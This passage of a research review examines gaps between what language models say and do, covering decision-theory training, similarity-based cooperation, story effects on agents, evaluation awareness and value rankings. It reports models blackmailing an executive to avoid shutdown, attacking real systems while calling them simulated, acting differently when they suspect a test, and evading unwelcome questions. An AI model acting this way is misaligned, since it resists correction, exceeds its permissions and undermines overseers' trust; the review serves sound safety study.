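On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal option and two moved the other way. Three of the 24 concerned a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties and three concerned Stag Hunts, so the effect spread to other practical problems. The remaining three were answers to abstract questions, as were both that moved the other way, so DTBench provides very little evidence of a change in abstract opinion. The evidence for that change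 comes from the direct questions about which theory is correct.

Kimi's opinions also changed less than its play in the training games, where it settled on defection. About two thirds of its evidential answers on DTBench stayed evidential. In another question, Kimi was told that users of a certain internet forum overwhelmingly favour one-boxing, then asked whether it agreed more with evidential or causal theory. It chose causal theory in 12% of answers before training and 25% afterwards. Asked whether the forum's advice about the twin dilemma was irrational, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training, so that question alone would not have revealed any change.

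The experiment shows that practice in particular choices can change the general theory a model professes. It doesn't show that the choices alone were responsible, because Kimi wrote out its reasoning before each answer and training reinforced both. In a printed answer from early in training, Kimi argues that identical instances will choose alike and should therefore cooperate. By the end, it responds to the same prompt by arguing that defecting is dominant. Over some 36,000 answers, Kimi practised the standard argument for causal theory as well as the act it recommends, so it is not very surprising that it later repeated the argument in a discussion of theory. Training a model to choose without writing any reasoning would better test whether practice alone is enough.

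Unrelated training can also change these attitudes. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four open models to behave as though their prompt contained a description of a risk-averse character. The training used open-ended decisions about subjects such as personal finance and research budgets. Afterwards, agreement with evidential theory on DTBench fell somewhat in all four models, and agreement with causal theory rose in three. Dhoot and colleagues consider the shift small and suggest that it is consistent with risk aversion. Someone who treats each gamble as evidence about what many copies will choose may consider all the gambles together, and may then see less reason to avoid risk, because the risks of many independent gambles tend to average out. But the models may not have made this connection, and the Kimi result would be easier to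 interpret if it were compared with results from a version of Kimi trained for as long on something unrelated.

### Telling a model how similar the other player is

Most agents will meet others that are only partly like themselves. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and told them the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They also instructed the models to maximise their own points. Each result is based on ten answers.

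Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as newer models had in *CoopEval*. The extra sentence had a large effect on six models: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. All six defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell to 0% at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed the two options throughout.

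The payoffs were 2, 0, 3 and 1, as in *CoopEval*. If "80% similar" means an 80% chance of making the same choice, the threshold for cooperating is 3/4 rather than 5/7. Many of the models instead assumed that the other agent would copy their decision with probability X and otherwise decide independently, which in this game usually means defecting. Cooperating then earns 2X and defecting earns 1, so the threshold is 1/2. The table compares the two readings.

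| Payoffs: both cooperate, lone cooperator, lone defector, both defect | Threshold if X is the chance of matching | Threshold if X is the chance of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 5, 1 | 71% | 33% |
| 2, 0, 3, 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 6, 1 | 60% | 20% |

Switching between 60% and 80% is roughly compatible with either reading of the original payoffs. The bottom row separates the two readings better. Kundu and colleagues also tested versions in which the other player's cooperation was worth more, including the one in that row, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once similarity reached 10% to 30%. This fits the copying interpretation, whereas the matching interpretation predicts a switch at a much higher similarity. The result also suggests that these models were calculating, since a general liking for similar agents wouldn't explain why the switch moved with the payoffs.

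Their written reasoning supports this. An AI judge found that all the models treated maximising their own payoff as important and rarely considered the players' total payoff. Arguments that similar reasoners will reach the same decision became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. Cooperation here doesn't require a model to give any weight to the other player's points, unlike the cooperation between friends or allies in the earlier stories.

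Haiku's strange pattern seems to come from switching between theories. In one answer at 80% similarity, it calculated 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. At 100%, the same calculation would have favoured cooperation by more, 2 points to 1. Instead, Haiku reasoned that both players think identically, so both would see that defecting is dominant and defect. Perhaps it treated "100% similar" as the usual textbook assumption that both players are rational. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same dominance argument at 100%, and its choices fit causal theory at every level.

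### Similar, different and random

Describing another agent as 80% similar or as 20% different should convey the same information. When the prompt used "different" or "dissimilar", Gemini's choices hardly changed and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. Gemma's choices can therefore appear to fit evidential decision theory under one wording and almost fit causal decision theory under another, so the theory it states could match its choices under at most one of them.

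An evidential reasoner should also consider where the similarity score comes from. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score was based on a particular test, such as moral dilemmas, personality questions or Newcomb-like problems. The source made little difference. When the models were told that the score came from die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. The other models may have calculated correctly from the score, but a random score is no evidence of how the other agent will choose.

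### Problems that don't look like puzzles

Nearly all of these questions are recognisable as decision theory. DTBench consists of decision theory problems, and Kundu and colleagues' prompt presents a payoff table and introduces the similarity score with the words "Here is the twist". The Kimi researchers kept terms such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "decision theory" out of their training prompts, but Kimi still reliably recognised the dilemma. When a model endorses one-boxing in theory and takes one box in practice, its answers may agree only because its training covered both kinds of test question.

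No published test seems to present a model with a Newcomb-like choice as an incidental part of ordinary work. Such a test might have two AI agents schedule jobs on a shared computer cluster for different laboratories. Each could request the time it needs or exaggerate to get ahead in the queue, and each would learn from a routine message that the other runs on the same model. Setting prices for rival shops would be a worse scenario, because cooperating would mean keeping prices high at the customers' expense. A model might refuse for that reason, whatever its decision theory, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users.

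A deployed agent would also have to judge how similar the other agent is to itself. Kundu and colleagues tested part of this by having five models rate one another's answers and reasoning, without seeing their own answers or knowing what the ratings were for. The models then played the dilemma with these ratings as similarity scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the models often disagreed. When the similarity score was their actual rate of agreement on this test, they almost always defected and earned an average of 1.02 points. When the score came from their own ratings, which were much higher, they mostly cooperated and earned 1.62. Whatever decision theory the models hold, they cooperated more because they overestimated how alike they were.

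## Agent tasks told as different stories or taken to be tests

An agent makes dozens of small choices during a task, such as what to read, whom to ask and when to stop, and the story around the task can influence each of them. Unlike a bare gamble, agent work also raises the question of whether the emails, colleagues and computers the model encounters are real.

### One investigation, three stories

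For *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games with the same structure. In one, a student investigates a disease outbreak on a tropical island; in another, a support engineer diagnoses a fault in a company's computers; in the third, a detective looks into a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. In each game, the agent first names the general category of the problem, then the specific disease, fault or suspect, and then answers two more questions, such as where the disease came from and how to treat it.

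At every turn, the agent picks an action from a menu: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test, or moving to another location. It can use each source only once per stage, and it carries only its answer from one stage to the next. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and the open model gpt-oss 120B played every game in ten personas, for a total of 1,890 sessions. Each persona is a short description of a personality, such as a methodical or a sociable learner. The table shows how the agents divided their actions, with the lowest and highest average among the three models. It omits moves, which make up the rest.

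| Action | Disease outbreak | Computer fault | Mansion theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 21–27% | 52–63% | 36–46% |
| Talking | 29–39% | 6–8% | 14–21% |
| Testing | 3–6% | 4–7% | 14–19% |

For these three actions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation between sessions as the persona did. But that ratio depends on which personas were used, and half of them don't suggest any particular action. When Wang and colleagues instead ordered GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions one type, that type became more common in eight of nine combinations of order and game. How closely GPT-4o followed the order still varied with the story.

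### How equivalent the games are

The computer game has five characters and the others have seven, which may explain a little of its low rate of talking. But the computer and outbreak games both have 12 documents, and the agents read more than twice as often in the computer game as in the outbreak game.

A more serious problem is that the agent can't know in advance whether a document or a conversation will be more useful. It has to guess from the story, and it can sensibly guess that a computer fault has left traces in the logs. Actions of the same type can also involve different work, since a "test" means running diagnostics for the engineer and checking alibis for the detective. Like the wages in Ruth's case, such details can justify a different choice.

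Wang and colleagues call the patterns narrative priors, habits that a story's setting activates regardless of the underlying decision. They argue that these habits aren't sensible adaptations, because they often correlate with failure. The evidence is mixed. In the computer game, agents that read more succeeded more often, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.35. In the outbreak game, talking correlated with success for Llama (0.18) and with failure for GPT-4o (−0.29), and had no significant correlation with success for gpt-oss. In the mansion, testing correlated with failure for Llama (−0.14) and gpt-oss (−0.25) but not for GPT-4o. Even the negative correlations don't show that the habits caused harm, since an agent that is making no progress may start to question more people.

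Wang and colleagues propose that the habits come from the models' training text, in which medicine is associated with consultation, computing with documentation and crime with forensic work. They didn't examine any training text, but they did predict that a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector, would lead to more talking than the average of the first three. It did, with talking making up 21.3% of GPT-4o's actions compared with an average of 17.7%. This supports their account, but a prediction that a number will be above average has a fair chance of coming true even if the account is wrong.

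They also replaced the names of the actions with codes, such as ACTION_ALPHA for reading, which should have weakened the pattern if the word "talk" had been drawing GPT-4o towards conversation. Instead, talking in the outbreak game rose from 31% to 52% of actions, and reading fell from 29% to 4%. Reading remained dominant in the computer game. Testing in the mansion rose from 18% to 32%, but with only seven sessions this could be chance. The setting therefore seems to matter more than the verbs. None of these experiments removed the story altogether, so they compare only concrete versions and can't show what an agent would do without a story.

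### Instructions that survive a change of story

The same persona often affected behaviour differently from one game to another. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one game identified the right one in another game only 10.4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The personas that carried over best from one game to another tended to have a consistent effect on particular actions. One persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". When Wang and colleagues rewrote it to value "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", the persona's consistency across games, measured as an average correlation, fell from 0.22 to 0.01. The new wording is obscure as well as abstract, so some of the drop may come from GPT-4o failing to interpret it.

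The score for a second persona, whose goal is to examine every resource once, fell from 0.86 to 0.37 after a similar rewrite. But in the main experiment the same persona had scored about zero with GPT-4o. Either the measure varies greatly between sets of runs, or the researchers calculated it differently the second time. They recommend naming actions rather than traits when instructing an agent, which is plausible but needs testing on current models, since all three models they used are old.

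### When the model says the situation is real

A detailed scenario can still look invented. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. The best-known evidence that this belief matters comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025.

In its main scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and that he is having an affair. Anthropic's researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when its assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction.

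The researchers then added a notice to Opus 4's instructions saying that the model was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and that it should consider which before proceeding. They ran this version 500 times. The table adds the run counts implied by their percentages.

| What Opus 4 said | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% (107 runs) | 55.1% (59 runs) |
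| Evaluation | 64.8% (324 runs) | 6.5% (21 runs) |
| Neither | 13.8% (69 runs) | not given |

Anthropic suggests that its tests may therefore underestimate how badly models would behave in less artificial situations. This would follow if believing the situation was real caused the blackmail. But the researchers sorted the runs afterwards by what Opus 4 had said, rather than assigning a belief to each run, so the groups may differ in other ways.

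Opus 4 may have reasoned more carefully in some runs than in others. Careful reasoning could lead it to notice both that the emails were suspiciously convenient and that blackmail is wrong. In those runs it would then write "evaluation" more often and commit blackmail less often, even if believing it was being evaluated had no effect on its choice. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its choice. In *Value Leakage*, for example, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for accurate estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often adjusted their estimates until the good cause benefited, while repeatedly stating in their reasoning that they meant to be unbiased.

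The researchers did assign the notice. Even if all 69 undecided runs ended in blackmail, the overall rate with the notice would be 30%, compared with at least 86% without it. If the prompts were otherwise the same, raising the question prevented most of the blackmail. The notice could have done this by making Opus 4 suspicious or by making it stop and think.

What a model says about being in a test can also be a poor guide to what it represents internally. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes of the internal activity of six open models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But the correlation between a probe's score for a prompt and what the model wrote about being in a test stayed below 0.19, roughly what a random direction in the model's activity would give. At least 93.9% of each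 model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, which left little variation for the probe to predict.

### Detail doesn't always make a scenario believable

According to a 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog, the company has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But good results are hard to interpret if models recognise the tests. Anthropic gave this reason for withholding the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, in a system card passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Haiku's output had often identified the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them when its output didn't mention it.

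More realistic emails might not stop models from suspecting a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks researchers want to test arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which surveys open models on agentic misalignment scenarios, also attributes awareness to how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario is. Adding people and stakes makes a decision more concrete, but stakes that are too dramatic can make it less believable.

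### Experiments that change the belief

A proper experiment has to change the model's belief that it is being tested in some runs and leave it unchanged in others. Researchers have tried to do this by intervening inside the model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet then mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more.

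The same neurons may affect both whether a model says it is being tested and whether it refuses harmful requests, which makes it hard to tell if one causes the other. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) examines QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Feng and colleagues found neurons whose activity changed when the model wrote that it was in a test. When they held 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level, such remarks nearly disappeared and the model refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals fell even in runs that contained no such remarks, and the loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall. The neurons also contributed directly to refusal. When Feng and colleagues preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals came back, while the remarks stayed rare.

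*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also reports results for the open model Kimi K2.5, in which awareness and harm are more clearly separate. Steering the model with the contrast between fiction and reality changed its awareness and harmfulness together. Another way of steering it reduced harm whether it raised or lowered awareness, which suggests that awareness alone did not determine how harmfully Kimi acted.

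### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

In some runs of the blackmail study, the model described the artificial situation as real. Mistaking a real situation for an artificial one is more dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

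In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. Its new assessment describes recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

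The clearest case is Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed each output that Mythos 5 had received from the systems to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the history. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only 1% that way during the incident. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original often didn't say whether the system was real. But the original had also described 72% of the outputs as part of a simulation.

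An unreleased research model provides a fairer comparison, because it spent a long stretch of its run deliberating about whether it was dealing with a real system. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence from that stretch to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original run.

### Changing the evidence midway

The assessment also includes experiments closer to what the blackmail study lacked. The researchers edited the evidence shown to the models, then restarted the models from points in the original records. The table shows how often two of the models then took unauthorised actions. For Opus 4.7, the figures include runs in which the model only read pages or data.

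| Model | Change to the record | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the system was live and on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
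| Opus 4.7 | Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |

At the decision point in the table, the signs of reality raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model's actions hardly changed. What a model says about its situation can therefore change a lot while its behaviour stays almost the same, which is another reason not to read the 55.1% and 6.5% in the blackmail study as the effect of belief. Only the plain statement deterred Mythos 5, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of runs.

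A model can recognise that a situation is real and still act badly because it wrongly believes it has permission. When Opus 4.7 was asked at various points in the record, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time it also said that it had permission. Because it already recognised the company as real, more proof of this made little difference, while signs that it lacked permission made a large difference.

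The research model responded more directly to stated beliefs. Near the end of its original run, it recognised a real company and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. It stopped every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. This is the strongest evidence in the assessment that a belief can control an action, though the researchers had to write the belief into the model's reasoning.

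In long tasks, unlike single questions, a model's own recent activity may outweigh an instruction. When a reminder to stay within the assigned systems was the last thing Mythos 5 read, it stopped in 90% of reruns. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. The reruns began with a history of harmful actions, so these rates don't show how often a model would start taking such actions.

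To compare models from the start of a task, the researchers built simulated versions of the exercises, with an automated auditor that tried to provoke misbehaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after saying that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. These runs, too, are sorted by what the models said, and they don't establish how the newer models would behave if they mistook real systems for simulated ones.

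### A test of restraint or a test of skill

In the blackmail study, Opus 4 behaved better when it said it was in a test. In the cybersecurity exercises, models justified harmful actions partly by calling their surroundings a simulation. These results are compatible because a model that suspects a test can pass the blackmail scenario by refraining, but passes a hacking exercise by breaking in. In the hacking exercise, it may also assume that nobody will get hurt.

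Other experiments support this distinction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models that detect a test may try to pass it or comply more readily with harmful requests because there seem to be no real consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between kinds of remarks that the open model Qwen3-32B makes about being tested. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries.

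Training may also make models too quick to assume they are in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so the assumption is usually correct during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training runs, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was fake. Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned to assume this whenever they are unsure whether they are in a simulation, but it found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

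## General value statements and choices in particular dilemmas

To find out what a model values, researchers can ask it whether, for example, truthfulness matters more than privacy. They can also describe a situation in which the two conflict and see which one the model gives up. The answer to the general question is a stated preference, and the choice is evidence of a revealed preference.

### Two rankings of the same values

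Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, drew 16 values, such as truthfulness, care and creativity, from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI published. To get each model's stated ranking, they asked it to choose between every pair of values, in both orders and five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions.

The revealed ranking is based on AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, an AI system learns that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Claude also listed the values behind each of the two possible actions. If a model chooses to report the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness and a loss for the values behind staying silent. The scoring method, LitmusValues, turns these results into Elo ratings, which are also used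 in chess and give more credit for beating a highly rated opponent.

An invented example with three values shows how the two rankings can differ. It counts wins instead of using Elo ratings, and compares each pair of values once in the general questions and ten times in the dilemmas.

| Value | Wins in general questions | Stated rank | Wins in dilemmas | Revealed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 2 of 2 | 1 | 9 of 20 | 2 |
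| Care | 1 of 2 | 2 | 6 of 20 | 3 |
| Privacy | 0 of 2 | 3 | 15 of 20 | 1 |

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

The rank differences are 1, 1 and 2, so their squares add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The correlation is negative because privacy moved from one end of the ranking to the other, even though truthfulness ranks above care in both rankings.

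A model that ranks truthfulness above privacy when asked in general, but chooses privacy in particular dilemmas, may be consistent. Suppose that in these dilemmas, choosing privacy prevents the publication of thousands of medical records, while choosing truthfulness only prevents a slightly flattering reference letter. Someone who thinks truthfulness matters more in general could sensibly protect the records every time. A ranking from dilemmas depends on how much of each value the writer put at stake, which a general question leaves out.

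### Privacy in fourteenth place and in first

Chiu and colleagues compared two rankings of 16 values for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one from the models' general statements and one from their choices in dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th in general and first in the dilemmas. The correlation between the rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Random orderings of 16 values often produce correlations this far from zero, so the rankings look unrelated rather than opposed.

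The revealed rankings weren't just noise, since they were more consistent than the stated ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude's revealed rankings scored 0.762 for agreement across five kinds of setting, such as healthcare and education, while its stated rankings scored 0.550 across the five wordings. GPT-4o's scores were closer together, at 0.692 for revealed rankings and 0.629 for stated ones.

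### A principle and the cases under it

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions and several cases for each. Their measure D compares how often a model endorses a principle with how often it follows it. GPT-4.1 answered yes when asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In a case where it controlled a car about to hit five pedestrians, it swerved into one other person to save them, but it would not swerve into two. Two deaths are still fewer than five, so a rule of saving the most lives can't explain both choices.

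Other pairings are less convincing. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and in the matching cases the model chooses a partner as "Peter" or "Kate". A belief about what people usually do doesn't commit anyone to choosing the same way. Comparing the two cases with each other is more informative. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner as Peter and the one with the higher income as Kate. It justified Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender.

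The table shows the average D for each kind of question.

| Questions about | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Risk | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Reciprocity | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Other choices | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| All 23 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Overall, the two models shifted about equally. GPT-4.1 shifted more on risk and reciprocity, and Gemini shifted more on moral dilemmas and other choices, but each row is based on only four to six general questions.

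Gu and colleagues also used Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.697 and Gemini 0.424, and they conclude that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. This doesn't follow, because the measure is calculated from the same two probabilities as D and contains no information about reasoning. It gives extra weight to departures from a nearly unanimous answer. A fall from 90% to 40% scores 0.75 and a fall from 75% to 25% scores 0.55, though D is 0.5 for both. GPT-4.1's higher average may only mean that it answered the general questions more one-sidedly.

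Gu and colleagues excluded a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the comparison because it gave neutral replies to about 84% of the general questions, although the prompts required a choice. But "it depends" is often the best answer to a general question about values, so excluding models that give it selects for models that will overstate their principles.

### Permission to answer "it depends"

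In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the measured agreement depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. They gave 24 models the 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from LitmusValues. In the forced version, a model had to pick one of two values or actions. In the expanded version, it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Mahajan and colleagues excluded these neutral answers when calculating the rankings.

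| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

Although the dilemmas and Llama's choices in them were the same, someone who used only the first method would conclude that Llama's stated values are poor predictors of its choices, while someone who used only the second would conclude that they are good predictors.

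Forced choice can create a gap between a model's stated values and its choices by turning indifference into a ranking. Sixteen values make 120 pairs. Suppose a model has a firm opinion about 30 of them and settles the other 90 by some irrelevant feature, such as which value comes first. Those 90 answers largely determine its stated ranking, which will disagree with its choices even if all 30 firm opinions match them. Letting the model abstain removes most of the arbitrary answers. Even the most decisive model in the study was neutral on 48.2% of the general questions, so the forced rankings probably included many arbitrary answers.

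Forced choice can also hide a gap between stated values and decisions by making weak leanings look like firm priorities. A model that would call most dilemmas undecidable still has to pick an action, and its picks may correlate highly with its stated ranking. When the models could abstain in the dilemmas too, some did so almost every time, including the 8B versions of Mistral 3. These models made too few choices to rank 16 values reliably, so their near-zero correlations don't show that they act against their principles.

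The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 may have a second cause. Chiu and colleagues' original questions ask, for instance, which value is more important, while the expanded questions ask which should take priority when the two conflict. The expanded wording is closer to what happens in a dilemma, so if the forced version kept the original questions, some of the rise may come from the new wording. The 0.7 figure also covers only the comparisons on which Llama gave a definite answer.

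Which version matters most depends on the intended use. The forced dilemmas resemble the situation of an agent that has to act at once, while the expanded version is closer to that of an agent that can stop and ask a person. In the second case, the agent's owner may want a high rate of "it depends" answers.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it always to favour the higher value. This rarely raised the correlation and often lowered it, including for every Claude model. The instruction is much stricter than the answers it came from, because the view that truthfulness should *generally* come before care doesn't imply that it should come first whatever the stakes. The models also had to infer which values supported each action, and their inferences may have differed from the labels used for scoring.

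### Values known and values acted on

Most of those dilemmas involve AI systems in dramatic situations, but *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary ones. Its dataset, VALACT-15K, is based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. In one, a separated mother is upset that her three-year-old will visit his father's new partner, who is putting up a bouncy castle. Each question offers four actions, each written to express a different one of ten basic human values, such as security, power or benevolence.

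Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions and rated themselves on a standard values questionnaire. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for a group of 47 people. With only ten values to compare, this difference is far too small to show that people are more consistent than models.

When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked for the action that best reflected it, four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when asked to answer as a person who holds that value. Gemini's accuracy dropped the most, by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% for the value of achievement. The models could usually act on a value when told to, so the low correlation must have another cause.

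One possible explanation is that the questionnaire is about the model's own values, while the scenarios are about the "most appropriate" action for somebody else. A person who values independence can still advise the mother to talk to her ex-partner.

The scenarios may also have answers that nearly everyone considers best. The value profiles of every pair of the ten models correlated at 0.99 or more, and the models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the people's. Individual people differed much more from one another, with correlations between pairs from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues take this difference between models and people as a sign that training has made models' values uniform. Some of the difference is noise, however, because each person could choose each value only about 43 times, compared with about 6,000 times for most of the models.

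### Asking for a price instead of a ranking

A ranking of privacy and truth can't show how much of one is worth how much of the other. Medical decisions allow a more exact comparison, because a doctor's willingness to diagnose depends on how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm. If a missed illness is k times as bad, and deferring isn't an option, the doctor should diagnose whenever the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + k). A model that reports a ratio of nine should diagnose above 10%. If it diagnoses only above 25%, its decisions imply a ratio of three.

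Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this idea to four diagnosis problems, including heart disease and diabetes. They asked each model for the probability of illness, a decision (ill, not ill or defer) and the penalty it would assign to each kind of error. They then worked out which penalties best explained the decisions. The table shows how many of a model's decisions matched the stated penalties and how many matched the inferred ones.

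| Model | Costs the model reported in general | Costs it reported for the specific case | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

Yamin and colleagues fitted the inferred costs to the decisions they were meant to match, which gives those costs an advantage. But that can hardly explain the whole gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. All the models tended to exaggerate how much more weight they gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm, a bit like people who overstate what they would pay. Giving the models the specific case didn't reliably make their reports more accurate.

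The inferred costs also changed when Yamin and colleagues added each model's own probability estimate to the prompt, because the models then deferred less. A revealed preference can therefore depend on the prompt as much as a stated one does.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in games where choices affect several players and the environment. It uses models' answers to preference questions to predict the outcome of each game's final round. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the player's own earnings.

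### Choosing the work and then doing it

In all these experiments except perhaps the games, the choices had no consequences. For example, a model told that it controls a car doesn't actually control one. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that Gu and colleagues' cases are hypothetical questions and don't reveal preferences. They gave 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, pairs of real tasks. Each model named its choice on the first line and then had to do that task.

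In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. When jobs were of similar length, they generally picked the shorter version more often if the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to choose questions that involved explaining concepts and to avoid those that involved making ethical judgments or recommending products. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, at odds of about six to one compared with otherwise similar questions.

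That last result shows that a general question about values can miss evasion. A model could sincerely rank truthfulness first and still avoid awkward questions, because avoiding a question doesn't require lying.

Some of the choices had little to do with the tasks. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever of two professional tasks came first by odds of 257 to 1, and Wang and colleagues had to remove such effects statistically. It is also unclear whether having to do the work affected the choices, because the models chose before starting and none of the three experiments has a matching version in which they choose and then stop. The team did not ask the models for general statements about the same tasks, so the results measure revealed preferences but not how far they differ from stated ones.

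### What the rankings forecast

Chiu and colleagues hoped that values inferred from dilemmas could give early warning of dangerous behaviour. Within their dilemmas, values and dangerous behaviour were strongly linked. Power seeking was 2.89 times as likely when creativity supported the chosen action as when it didn't, and 0.22 times as likely when truthfulness did. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet attached both the value labels and the risk labels to the actions, so these figures partly reflect how it wrote and labelled the dilemmas.

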